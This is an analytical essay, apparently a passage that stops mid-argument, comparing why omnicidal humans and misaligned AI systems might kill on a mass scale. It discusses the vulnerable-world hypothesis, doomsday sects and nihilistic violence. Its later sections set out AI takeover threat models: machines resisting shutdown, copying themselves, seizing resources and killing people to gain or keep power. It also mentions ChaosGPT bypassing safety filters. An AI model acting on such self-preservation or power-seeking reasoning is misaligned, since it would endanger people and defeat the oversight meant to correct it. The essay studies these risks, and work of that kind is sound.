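# Terminal and instrumental motives for mass destruction in human and AI rogues

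## What separates wanting destruction from using it

An agent may kill on a vast scale because it wants the deaths for their own sake, which philosophers call a terminal motive, or because it thinks the deaths would help it get something else, which they call an instrumental motive. The distinction matters to the study of catastrophic risk because two much-feared kinds of rogue seem to differ in their motives. Some humans have wanted humanity dead, whereas an AI system that escaped its developers' control would, on most accounts, want something else and kill people only because they were in the way.

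Suppose two rogues can each release the same catastrophe. One is a man who believes that the human race ought not to exist. The other is an AI system whose goal is to run as many calculations as possible, while people control the electricity and can switch it off. For the first week, the two attacks might look identical. But the man would carry on even if someone offered to hand over the power stations, if he learned that he would die in the attack, or if a few thousand people turned up alive on a remote island. Any of these changes would give the AI reason to reconsider. Whether it would actually hold back is harder to say, and much of the disagreement about AI risk concerns that question.

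*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the standard definitions. A terminal goal is something an agent cares about for its own sake, like fun or delicious food. An instrumental goal is something it cares about because it helps to get something else. People make plastic because it is useful, and hardly anyone loves making it for its own sake, so factories would switch to a cheaper and better material if one came along. In the case of mass killing, a substitute is another act that would serve the agent's goal equally well without the killing.

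Saying that an AI "wants" something can simply mean that it is goal-driven, which the philosopher Adam Bales defines in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* as selecting actions on the basis that they promote some goal. It need not imply that the AI has feelings, such as hatred. Deaths can also be a side effect rather than an end or a means. A mill owner who poisons a river to get rid of his waste does not want the fish dead and gains nothing from their dying. An AI might kill people in the same way while doing something for other reasons.

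### Losing control and dying out

In this report, a rogue is any person, group or AI system that acts outside all legitimate control and could cause a catastrophe. Writers on AI often use the word more narrowly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), for instance, distinguishes malicious people who misuse AI from AI that pursues goals at odds with human values, and uses "AI going rogue" only for the latter. The wider definition allows the same questions to be asked about a doomsday sect and a machine. In a single-rogue scenario, one rogue is enough to cause the catastrophe, however many other actors are peaceful.

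AI rogues can have terminal motives for destruction as well as instrumental ones, because people can give machines their own goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes ChaosGPT, an open-source project that appeared a month after the release of the language model GPT-4. The project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an autonomous agent with instructions that included "destroy humanity". The agent made a feeble attempt, compiling research on nuclear weapons and sending some tweets.

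Three more terms describe outcomes. Takeover means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. Disempowerment means that humans suffer a lasting loss of control over the future, whether or not people die. Omnicide means the killing of all human beings. Discussions of AI risk easily conflate these outcomes, but an analysis of motive must keep them separate because a rogue may want one without wanting or needing the others.

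Bales further divides disempowerment into three kinds. AI systems might dominate people by exercising illegitimate power over what they do. They might incapacitate people, leaving them unable to find food and shelter or build a worthwhile life. Or they might disenfranchise humanity, ending its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. He treats extinction as a related but separate subject. Disenfranchisement would make extinction more likely, since many of those decisions now rest with people who care whether humanity continues. Extinction would also end humanity's influence, but people could lose that influence and still survive.

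Humanity could lose control of its future without suffering an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could gradually replace human labour and thought in the economy, culture and government, weakening people's influence over all three without an abrupt takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes loss of control, mass death and extinction. Humans might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any say in where civilization was going. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill a scattered population, some of it little dependent on modern infrastructure. The forum post *Levels of Doom* complains that treating these outcomes as the same makes it harder for people to disagree about anything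 in particular.

Disempowering humanity would give the AI most or all of what it wanted, but it would be worthless to the man who wants everyone dead, except perhaps as a step toward killing them.

### Easy destruction and tempting destruction

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its current "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, and the world has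 no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. The motives of its many actors also vary as widely as human motives do. Many pursue money, power, status or comfort, while a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is lower than the name suggests. Fifteen per cent of the present population is more than a billion people, but the great majority would survive. Bostrom set the bar low because he was asking what would justify drastic political change, and he defines a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe. Applying his conclusions to omnicide requires further argument.

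Two of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes bear on motive. In a Type-1 vulnerability, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. He imagines a history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No single bomber could ruin civilization, but hundreds of them, acting independently, would each destroy a city. In a harsher variant, the task would take a semi-skilled team of five a year, but one success kills billions. Bostrom thinks civilization would then probably fall within a few years, and this variant is fully a single-rogue scenario. In both cases, the danger arises because the capability spreads to people whom almost everyone else would regard as mad or wicked. Only an actor with what he calls "quite unusual values" would do such a thing at great sacrifice and risk to himself.

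In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and their situation gives them an incentive to do it, even though destruction is no easier than before. Bostrom's example is an alternative Cold War. In the actual one, each superpower came to have weapons that could survive a surprise attack, above all on submarines, so neither could strike without expecting retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have come through relatively unscathed, the other side would have perished, and both would have known it. Two governments with no wish to destroy anyone might then have gone to war out of fear of each other. A handful of actors with this power is no great worry if only one in a million would choose to use it, but it is a worry if the incentive would move actors with normal motives.

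The two motives call for different remedies. Bostrom argues that deterrence is inadequate against the apocalyptic residual, even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught. Type-2a actors do respond to their circumstances, so a modest change in those circumstances or in their attitudes might be enough to prevent destruction. The first-strike world, for example, would be much less alarming if the two rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

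The man who wants everyone dead clearly fits the Type-1 scenario. The misaligned AI of the example is more like a government in the Type-2a scenario. It has the power to destroy and no desire to kill for its own sake, but its situation gives it a reason. This comparison is an interpretation that Bostrom does not make. The actors in his model have "recognizably human" motives, and when he connects Type-2a with advanced AI, he means the human developers, who may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing their lead to someone less careful. An AI's terminal goals might be stranger than any in the apocalyptic residual, but it resembles the government in what it would want as a means, because security, resources and freedom from interference are useful to agents with very different ends. This is also why many writers expect AI systems to seek power.

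Human rogues, too, can have either terminal or instrumental motives. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use an easily made bomb, includes haters, nihilists, avengers, the deluded and the merely curious. It also includes extortionists, who would destroy a city as a means of getting money. Membership depends on what people would be willing to do, so the group includes some whose reasons are instrumental.

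### What to ask of a rogue

A more recent classification, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends to kill. The categories are, in order, nobody, states, institutions such as companies, individuals, and AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes under the earliest. The paper illustrates each category with a short story. In the one where nobody intends harm, machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels cover the farmland, and most of the remaining people starve. By analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, an omnicide also counts as intentional if someone means to kill only some people and nearly everyone dies as a result.

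The scheme is exhaustive, which is useful for anyone who wants to be sure that no route has been overlooked, but it tells one who intends the deaths and leaves open why. Their company in conflict with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip for its own safety. Their terrorists plot to kill everybody because they want everybody dead. Both count as intentional omnicide by human beings, under neighbouring headings, and yet the company would presumably have called off its attack in exchange for a credible promise of safety. Three questions bring out the difference, and they apply to any rogue, human or artificial:

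1. Would it accept a substitute?
2. Does it need to survive the attack?
3. Would it stop before the last person is dead?

An agent that kills as a means to some other goal can accept a substitute that achieves that goal, but an agent whose terminal goal is human deaths cannot, because no act that spares people gives it what it wants. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines rulers willing to kill much of their own population if that helped them keep power. An AI police force that reliably suppressed resistance would weaken their reason to kill, because they could then hold power without it, even though the force might also seem to make killing easier. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the general point that in a well-functioning mind, instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful.

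An agent with an instrumental motive for destruction would accept a substitute in principle, but the substitute has to serve its goal as well as destruction would, including in the resources it takes. An AI might be able to get what it wanted by disempowering people, or by coercion (getting them to comply by threatening harm), and still prefer to kill them because that would take fewer resources. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) compares this to executing a criminal because jailing him would take more: an AI with no dislike of humans might wipe them out as the most efficient way to prevent their opposition.

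Not every omnicidal person is as immovable as the man in the example. Critch and Tsimerman imagine terrorists who want to punish humanity for its crimes, make way for AI, end human suffering, or feel the ultimate power over others. Someone who kills to end suffering has an instrumental motive, and a cure for suffering would be a substitute. But nobody has such a cure to offer, so he may behave exactly as if he wanted the deaths for their own sake. Whether a rogue can be dissuaded depends on whether there is a substitute that he believes in and that somebody could actually provide.

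The need to survive separates the two rogues less cleanly. A person who wants only that everyone should die can die with the rest, and may think he ought to. An agent with further plans usually has to survive to carry them out. As the slogan "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" suggests, a robot sent for coffee has a reason to avoid trucks even if it has no fear of death. But if self-sacrifice were the surest way to get the coffee delivered, a robot without a survival instinct might give itself up more readily than a human would. An instrumentally motivated AI needs its goal to be pursued after the attack, by itself or by something else. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about AI, the machines build a self-contained economy that can run without people, and only then exterminate the people.

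The last question matters because Sienicki and Sienicki insist that there would be scattered survivors. Each further death is likely to take more effort, as the people who remain are harder to find. A rogue that wants omnicide has reason to continue anyway, because even one survivor means failure. A rogue that only wants people out of its way can stop once the survivors can no longer obstruct it and hunting them down would take more effort than it is worth. Critch and Tsimerman's definition counts "all or almost all" deaths as omnicide, so it doesn't distinguish killing everyone from leaving a few survivors.

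Yet the stopping point exists only if the killers' motive is to remove opposition. In the same story about AI, the people left after the war live pleasantly under machine rule and threaten nobody. When the machines begin to harvest the biosphere for building materials and fuel, they kill everyone who is left. Their motive is instrumental throughout.

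## The view that people who want everyone dead are the worse danger

The argument for fearing omnicidal people more than misaligned machines is that little could stop such people. Someone who wants everyone dead will not settle for anything else, does not need to survive the attack, and has nothing to lose that others could threaten. If he also has the means, he can carry out the attack even if everyone else is peaceful.

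The claim about threats can be put as a rough inequality. Suppose an attacker values success at V, expects to succeed with probability p, and would suffer a loss C if he failed and the authorities punished him. He has reason to attack if pV is greater than (1 − p)C. Punishment counts only if he fails, because success would leave no police, courts or avengers. Most criminals can be deterred because C is large. For a man who intends to die anyway, C is close to nothing, so the attack looks worthwhile to him however small p is. This helps explain why Bostrom thinks that even the certainty of getting caught would not deter everyone. The remaining option is to make p zero, by keeping the man from getting the means or by stopping him before he acts.

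Governments would also have little to negotiate about with people who want everyone dead. Terrorists usually want to send a message, which gives a government something to grant or refuse. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, the fullest study of whether terrorists could destroy humanity, point out that killing everyone would leave nobody to hear the message. They acknowledge that the killer might be addressing God, nature, aliens or some future species, but none of these can make concessions on humanity's behalf.

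### How many people it would take

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, belongs to an apocalyptic residual that nothing would deter. He has no survey data, but argues that human character and circumstances vary so much that for any action, however wicked or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it. He adds that the fraction would probably grow after the first attack, because everyone would then have the idea in mind.

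If a single person could destroy civilization, talking 7,999 of these 8,000 people out of it would achieve nothing as long as the last one had the means. Bostrom argues that persuasion would help only a little even if destroying civilization took many attackers.

Nobody knows how destructive the next dangerous technology will be, or how many willing people it would take to devastate civilization with it. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people. Reaching it would take 1,200 successful attacks if each killed a million people, but only two if each killed a billion. He suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so a technology that lets an average person kill a million people might just as easily let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

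Suppose a programme of education or psychiatry halved the residual, from 8,000 people to 4,000. That would prevent devastation only if the number of people needed to cause it lay between those two figures. Halving the residual would make no difference if ten people were enough, or if it took 100,000. On a logarithmic scale, 4,000 and 8,000 differ by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty about the number needed is spread evenly over three orders of magnitude, halving the residual removes 0.30 ÷ 3, or about 10 per cent, of the risk. If it is spread over six, the reduction is about 5 per cent. Bostrom says only that the uncertainty covers "several" orders of magnitude, but he also estimates a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent.

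This reasoning tacitly assumes that the residual is already large enough to cause devastation with almost any technology in the range. If 8,000 lay halfway along a range of three orders of magnitude, halving it would cut the chance of devastation from 50 per cent to 40, a reduction of one fifth. Persuasion is therefore worth more if the residual is small. On Bostrom's assumption, however, halving the risk over three orders of magnitude would require the residual to shrink about thirtyfold, to some 250 people worldwide.

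In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the residual isn't fixed, because totalitarian regimes and ideologies create a significant fraction of it. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, opposing totalitarianism would reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilization, but the intense surveillance that Bostrom considers as a remedy might increase it. This is a reasonable conjecture, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and Ćirković doesn't estimate the fraction. By Bostrom's arithmetic, removing that fraction would make little difference unless it were very large.

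A more basic problem with using the 8,000 in an argument about omnicide is that many people in Bostrom's residual, which includes extortionists and the curious, would be horrified if everyone died. Kallenborn and Ackerman, who ask specifically about extermination, say it is almost certain that "at least a handful" of the world's eight billion people would decide on it. Their figure isn't based on a count either. Still, a handful is a much better guess than 8,000 at the number of people who want everyone dead, and it is enough in a single-rogue scenario.

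### Who would press the button

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines a world in which every citizen has a doomsday button and asks who would press it. Most of the people the public fears would not. Governments want people to rule and political terrorists want to change society, so both need humanity to survive. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, whose aim of reclaiming Northern Ireland would hardly have been helped by human extinction. Even suicide bombers usually die so that their own people can live. To cause what Torres calls "true omnicide", a person must want everyone else to die and be willing to die too.

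That leaves a few kinds of people who might want everyone dead. Kallenborn and Ackerman think individuals might come to want this for many personal reasons, such as depression that turns into hatred of humanity or a delusion that a voice has ordered the end of the world. They think three ideologies could plausibly lead groups to want it.

They call one of these cathartic utopianism, the belief that the present world is so corrupt that it must perish before a better one can begin. Versions of the belief exist at the edges of most major religions, in new religious movements and among groups who expect salvation from UFOs. Some believers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild, while others expect all bodily life to end and something immortal to remain. Only those who think they must bring about the end themselves are dangerous, since the rest prepare and wait for it.

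Extreme environmentalists believe that humanity, or at least its civilization, must be eliminated so that the rest of nature can flourish. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite the Gaia Liberation Front, which calls humankind a "virus" and a "cancer" in its manifesto, and the Finnish writer Pentti Linkola, who said he would press a button without hesitation if it would kill him and millions of other people. Millions of deaths would still leave most of humanity alive. Ted Kaczynski, the American mail bomber known as the Unabomber, wanted to get rid of industrial civilization and had no particular wish to exterminate people.

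Strong negative utilitarianism is the moral doctrine that we should minimize suffering, rather than maximize happiness as ordinary utilitarians believe. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart argued that, under this doctrine, a ruler who could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would seem to have a duty to do it, since the dead do not suffer. He called this ruler the benevolent world-exploder and considered the objection fatal to the doctrine. Most philosophers who discuss the argument treat it as a reason to reject the doctrine, but someone could accept the conclusion instead.

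People who share an ideology may be trying to bring about different outcomes. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilization, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. These aims are largely independent of motives, so two environmentalists with the same grievance can want different things, as the Gaia Liberation Front and Kaczynski did. Only someone with the fourth aim wants omnicide. Many dangerous people have just one of the four as their ultimate goal, so a list of everyone who ever threatened the world greatly overstates the number who wanted human extinction.

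### Aum Shinrikyo, RISE and the suicidal sects

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that drew on Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas, is the usual example of a group that tried to end the world. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to start the coming apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. On 20 March 1995, Aum members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. Kallenborn and Ackerman count 13 deaths and thousands of injuries, while Torres's *Agential Risks* gives 12 deaths.

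Aum's aim was the third on Torres's list, an apocalyptic war. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a summary of Kallenborn and Ackerman's work, describes it as a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The sect expected people with great karma and people under its own protection to survive. Asahara's role as a new Christ also required survivors. Aum is therefore a poor example of the strongest case, because it wanted survivors and its leader expected to be one of them, so it had things to lose. It attacked anyway, perhaps because people who expect supernatural protection discount ordinary threats. Aum pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons after it tried and failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament.

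RISE, a small environmentalist group in Chicago in the 1970s, came closer to wanting omnicide. It hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, but it got nowhere near doing so. Success would have counted as omnicide under Critch and Tsimerman's definition, because nearly everyone would have died. Yet RISE too needed some people to live, namely its own members. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that this also limited how it could attack, because a group that means to repopulate the Earth cannot make it uninhabitable.

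Other sects have been willing to die without trying to kill everyone else. In March 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American group, killed themselves, believing they would board a spacecraft travelling behind a comet. In Uganda, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God killed 778 people after a prophecy failed and members grew restless. Torres found it striking that, as of 2016, no notable group had been both suicidal and omnicidal.

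This considerably weakens the view as an account of groups, because the organizations with the grandest plans for killing were also planning their own future, while those that had given up on this world mainly wanted to leave it. It has less bearing on individuals. Torres thinks the two boys who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 would probably have pressed a doomsday button if they had had one. That is speculation, and their actual grudge was against their school, but they certainly combined murder with suicide.

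### The Palm Springs bombing

In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote that no non-state actor had explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism as its platform. An attack in 2025 came close enough to being a counterexample that the claim is worth reconsidering.

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, destroying the building. Hernandez (2025), in *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*, reported that investigators believed the bomber was the only person killed and that four others were injured. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to "pro-mortalism", anti-natalism and opposition to pro-life ideology, which it describes as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent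 and that non-existence is best. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) quotes a recording in which the bomber allegedly said, "Basically I'm anti-life."

*Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, published by Just Security and written by analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an extremism research organization, gives the most useful account of his beliefs. It identifies him as a follower of efilism, a small anti-natalist movement whose name comes from "life" spelled backwards. He saw life as a form of suffering and believed that bombing the clinic would prevent future suffering. His reasoning was very close to that of the benevolent world-exploder, though he applied it to a single building.

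Read strictly, the 2023 statement probably still stands, because the bomber was one man and he followed efilism, which concerns consent to birth rather than the total amount of suffering. But Kallenborn and Ackerman count individuals as well as groups among terrorist actors, and they described negative utilitarianism as a philosophical basis for a motive that nobody had yet acted on. Someone has now acted on a very similar motive. It would be safer to say that no organization has adopted the doctrine.

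The case gives mixed support to the view that such people are beyond deterrence. The Justice Department called the attack a suicide bombing, although OPB reported in June 2025 that investigators had not said whether the man intended to kill himself. If he did, he had at least one of the traits that the strongest case requires. But he chose a target that symbolized the creation of life, and attacking a clinic is an unlikely way to pursue human extinction. His beliefs may well have implied that everyone should die, but these accounts do not show that he planned to bring that about.

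Prosecutors alleged that a man in Washington state who shared his views had sent him materials and stayed at his home. According to OPB, the same man appears to have posted for years in an anti-natalist forum, where in 2016 he spoke of recruiting others. These were allegations in a criminal complaint, and no court had tested them. If they are true, the belief that non-existence is best can bring at least two people together, though that is far fewer than Aum Shinrikyo had.

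### Violence for its own sake

Since 2025, governments have had a category that seems designed for people who want destruction for its own sake. The FBI defines a "nihilistic violent extremist" as someone who commits crimes in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society at large and a wish to make it collapse through chaos (quoted in full in Clifford 2026, *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*). According to PolitiFact, the FBI's director told a Senate committee in September 2025 that the bureau had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations and that "a large chunk" of them fell into this category.

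European officials also use the term. Luxembourg Police's *Europol-led action against nihilistic violent extremist network "The Com"* (2026) cites a 2026 terrorism report by Europol, the EU's police agency, that describes nihilistic violent extremism as a destabilizing ideology with some adherents who explicitly seek to undermine the structures of society. The EU's counter-terrorism coordinator called it "violence for the sake of violence" in an interview carried by Fortune (2026). The article also notes that Europol keeps no statistics on it, partly because of how people define it.

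These statements are poor evidence that a growing number of people want to kill everyone, because the people under the label want different things. Clifford, who analyses extremism for a threat-intelligence company, wants to abandon the term. Some of the groups it covers, including one called No Lives Matter, are neo-Nazis who hope that a collapse will make room for white supremacy. They want to destroy society as a means, and they expect to live in the society that replaces it. Members of 764, a network that blackmails children, seem to want sexual gratification, violence and standing among their peers. Clifford has seen members of such networks boast about their new status as a terrorist threat. Official condemnation is part of the reward for them, so deterrence fails in a different way.

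Unlike Clifford, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue think nihilistic violence exists. They link it to at least eight incidents of mass violence in the United States in 2024, which caused twice as many deaths as attacks by ideological extremists. But they also think officials misapply the label, and cite the Palm Springs bombing as an example. The FBI called the bombing nihilistic, but the bomber had a moral theory and, in posts that appear to be his, described nihilists as "sociopathic".

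Wanting to kill people is far less extreme than wanting to kill everyone, even when the violence has no further political purpose. An attacker who wants a certain number of victims can be satisfied with that number, and one who wants notoriety needs a living audience. The closest case in this material to someone who wants everyone dead is a 15-year-old girl who killed two people and then herself at a school in Wisconsin in December 2024. Her manifesto called humanity "filth", but most of the rest concerned her own grievances. It is unclear from the manifesto whether she would have wanted the whole species dead. But she combined contempt for humanity with a willingness to die, and she needed no organization or ideology to do so.

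### Killing everyone for a good cause

The main objection to this view is that hardly any of these people wanted deaths for their own sake. Aum wanted a purified world, the extreme environmentalist wants forests and animals to flourish, and the world-exploder wants an end to pain. If their motives are instrumental, like those of the misaligned AI they were supposed to contrast with, it looks arbitrary to say that only the AI might accept a deal.

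The objection is right about the motives, but an instrumental motive makes a rogue easier to stop only if someone can provide another way to achieve the rogue's goal and the rogue believes it would work. Nobody can offer the world-exploder another way to end all suffering. The distinction between terminal and instrumental motives therefore matters less than it first seemed.

That test gives different results for the three ideologies, and for different people within each. A person who objects only to birth could be satisfied without killing if people stopped having children. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants humanity to disappear this way, and it rejects violence and coercion. A pro-mortalist, who thinks the living would be better off not existing, would not be satisfied by an end to births. The Palm Springs bomber held both beliefs, and it matters a great deal which one motivated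 him.

Environmentalists like Kaczynski would settle for the end of industry, but nobody can offer that and few people would want to. An apocalyptic believer's doctrine may itself provide a substitute for mass killing, since believers who expect God or aliens to destroy the world have no need to do it themselves. Whether a sect stockpiles food or attacks a city can depend on a point of theology, which a leader can change more easily than a government can create a paradise.

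Instrumental motives are also open to argument about facts. Someone who wants to kill all humans in order to end suffering must suppose that no worse suffering would follow, although wild animals would go on suffering without us. Torres points out that a negative utilitarian would prefer a method likely to kill everyone to one that would leave more people in misery. He may not care what happens to him, but an attack that left billions of people sick and starving would be a disaster by his own standards, so the inequality above must again include the harm of failure. A consistent world-exploder should therefore hold off unless he is very likely to succeed, while a person who simply hates people has no such reason to wait.

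The strongest case for this view, then, applies fully only to a narrow class of people, those who want everyone dead for its own sake and those who have a further goal but could not believe in any other way to reach it. The claims about substitutes and deterrence are hard to dispute for this class, but most of the people and groups usually cited in support of the view fall outside it.

### Why groups have been a safeguard

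Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm any time soon, though they do not rule it out. By existential harm they mean extinction or the global collapse of civilization, so their estimate for omnicide alone should be no higher. They also admit that direct evidence is impossible to get because nobody would be left to study a success, which means that anyone assessing the risk has to work from failures.

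One reason for reassurance is that the need for accomplices stops most of the few people who want everyone dead. At present it is much harder for one person to cause such harm than for a group, and in most cases every member of the group would need to share the aim. People join violent groups because of a brother, a lover or a taste for excitement, but few would go along with the death of everyone they know for reasons like these. Persuading a group to seek extinction takes an ideology, and far fewer ideologies can do this than there are private reasons for one unhappy person to wish for extinction. The groups that planned to kill on the largest scale fit this explanation, since they promised their own members a place among the survivors.

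Their other reasons concern capability and circumstances. These do not help decide who would be worse in a single-rogue scenario, which assumes that somebody already has the means. Even the filter depends on how much help a person needs, and Kallenborn and Ackerman name artificial intelligence among the technologies that may lower the barriers considerably. If a machine could do the accomplices' work, a person who wanted everyone dead would no longer have to find anyone who agreed with him.

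## The view that a misaligned AI would kill everyone as a means

People who want everyone dead are rare. Those who worry more about misaligned AI expect that almost any capable system with ambitious goals would have a reason to kill everyone, because it could achieve those goals better without people. This could be true even of a system whose goal was to play chess or cure a disease.

### From a chess robot to human extinction

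The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early form of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It would try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it could then play no more chess. More computing power would improve its game, so it would break into other machines and copy itself. It would also protect its goal from tampering, because a robot that preferred draughts would play less chess. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would seek space, time, energy and matter, and would have no particular reason to care whom it hurt to get them.

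Omohundro called these tendencies drives and thought they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalls that he had expected people to respond by working out how to design safe systems, but that some audience members stood up and screamed at him.

Bostrom turned the idea into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become kinder just by becoming more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these make any of those final goals more likely to be achieved. Bostrom lists surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's thinking and technology, and acquiring more resources.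 Later writers often group these under the term "power".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrate convergence with three deliberately unrealistic goals: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping a reward button pressed. Factories would help an AI pursue any of these goals, by making computers, diamonds, or weapons to guard the button. A real AI would probably have many strange goals at once, and it would want large-scale industry if even one of them benefited from it.

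People could get in a misaligned AI's way by switching it off, retraining it, or building a second AI with different goals, which might be a far more serious rival than they are. They also occupy land and consume energy that the first AI could use. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that even an AI that wanted only to calculate pi would have reason, in many situations, to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, quotes Bostrom's observation that human beings might be threats and are certainly resources, and Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

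None of this would lead to killing if the AI cared enough about people, so the argument also needs a reason to expect that it wouldn't care enough. Soares gives one in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Developers do not write a modern AI's goals line by line. They adjust a huge system until it does well in training, and many different goals can produce the same good performance. Natural selection favoured a taste for sweet and fatty food because it helped people eat well, and it favoured people who had children, but their descendants invented Oreos and birth control. Soares thinks an AI's helpfulness could likewise conceal aims that diverge from ours once it has more options.

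People who hold this view differ in how sure they are. Bostrom wrote only that one could begin to see the outlines of an argument for fearing existential catastrophe as the default outcome. Holden Karnofsky thinks disaster is likely if developers build powerful systems by trial and error and take no specific countermeasures (*Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Cold Takes). Soares says that building superhuman AI any time soon with anything like present methods would be "a death sentence".

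### Killing to win, killing to keep power, and killing by expansion

An AI might kill people to gain power. In Stuart Russell's example in Scientific American, a robot told to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. The number of deaths would depend on how many people resisted and how effectively, so an AI that frightened everyone into surrender might kill hardly anyone.

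An AI that had already won might kill the survivors to keep its power. They would be weak, but humans would already have built one powerful AI and might build another. Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long future. If the survivors had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing serious trouble (an invented figure), the chance of their doing so at least once in 10,000 years would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An AI planning that far ahead might think killing them was worth the effort, unless it could make them harmless with less effort.

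People might also die as a side effect, without the AI deciding anything about them. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, for example, people starve when solar panels cover the farmland. Soares expects such deaths, saying that if AIs care nothing for us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. A superhuman AI might wipe out or enslave people to stop them threatening its power, or it might use its power for a catastrophic purpose, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Tarsney also allows that the loss of human power might be a catastrophe in itself, even if nobody died.

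What could save people depends on whether their deaths would be a means or a side effect. An AI that kills to win or keep power is trying to stop people from interfering with it, and there may be ways to do that without killing them. When deaths are a side effect, they serve no purpose that the AI could achieve another way. People would survive only if it gave up some of the land or energy it could otherwise use, and it would need a reason to do that.

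For this reason, an AI's lack of hatred does not reassure people who hold this view. Few agents care enough about humanity to want it dead, but a great many might be indifferent to it, and an indifferent AI would have no more reason to spare a city than a construction company has to spare an anthill. Bostrom guessed that his apocalyptic residual might be one person in a million. By contrast, if the argument from convergence is right, nearly every misaligned AI with enough power and ambition would be dangerous.

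### Whether having goals leads to seeking power

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun reject an early premise of the argument. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they say people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors, who were often violent primates. Orangutans are also among the most intelligent animals, but they live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.

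This is a good argument against expecting machines to want survival or power for their own sake. But Omohundro's robot wants them only as a means to playing chess, and Zador and LeCun do not explain why an intelligent machine would fail to notice that it cannot play once someone has switched it off. Their claim that intelligence will serve the goals we set also assumes that developers can set those goals reliably, which Soares denies.

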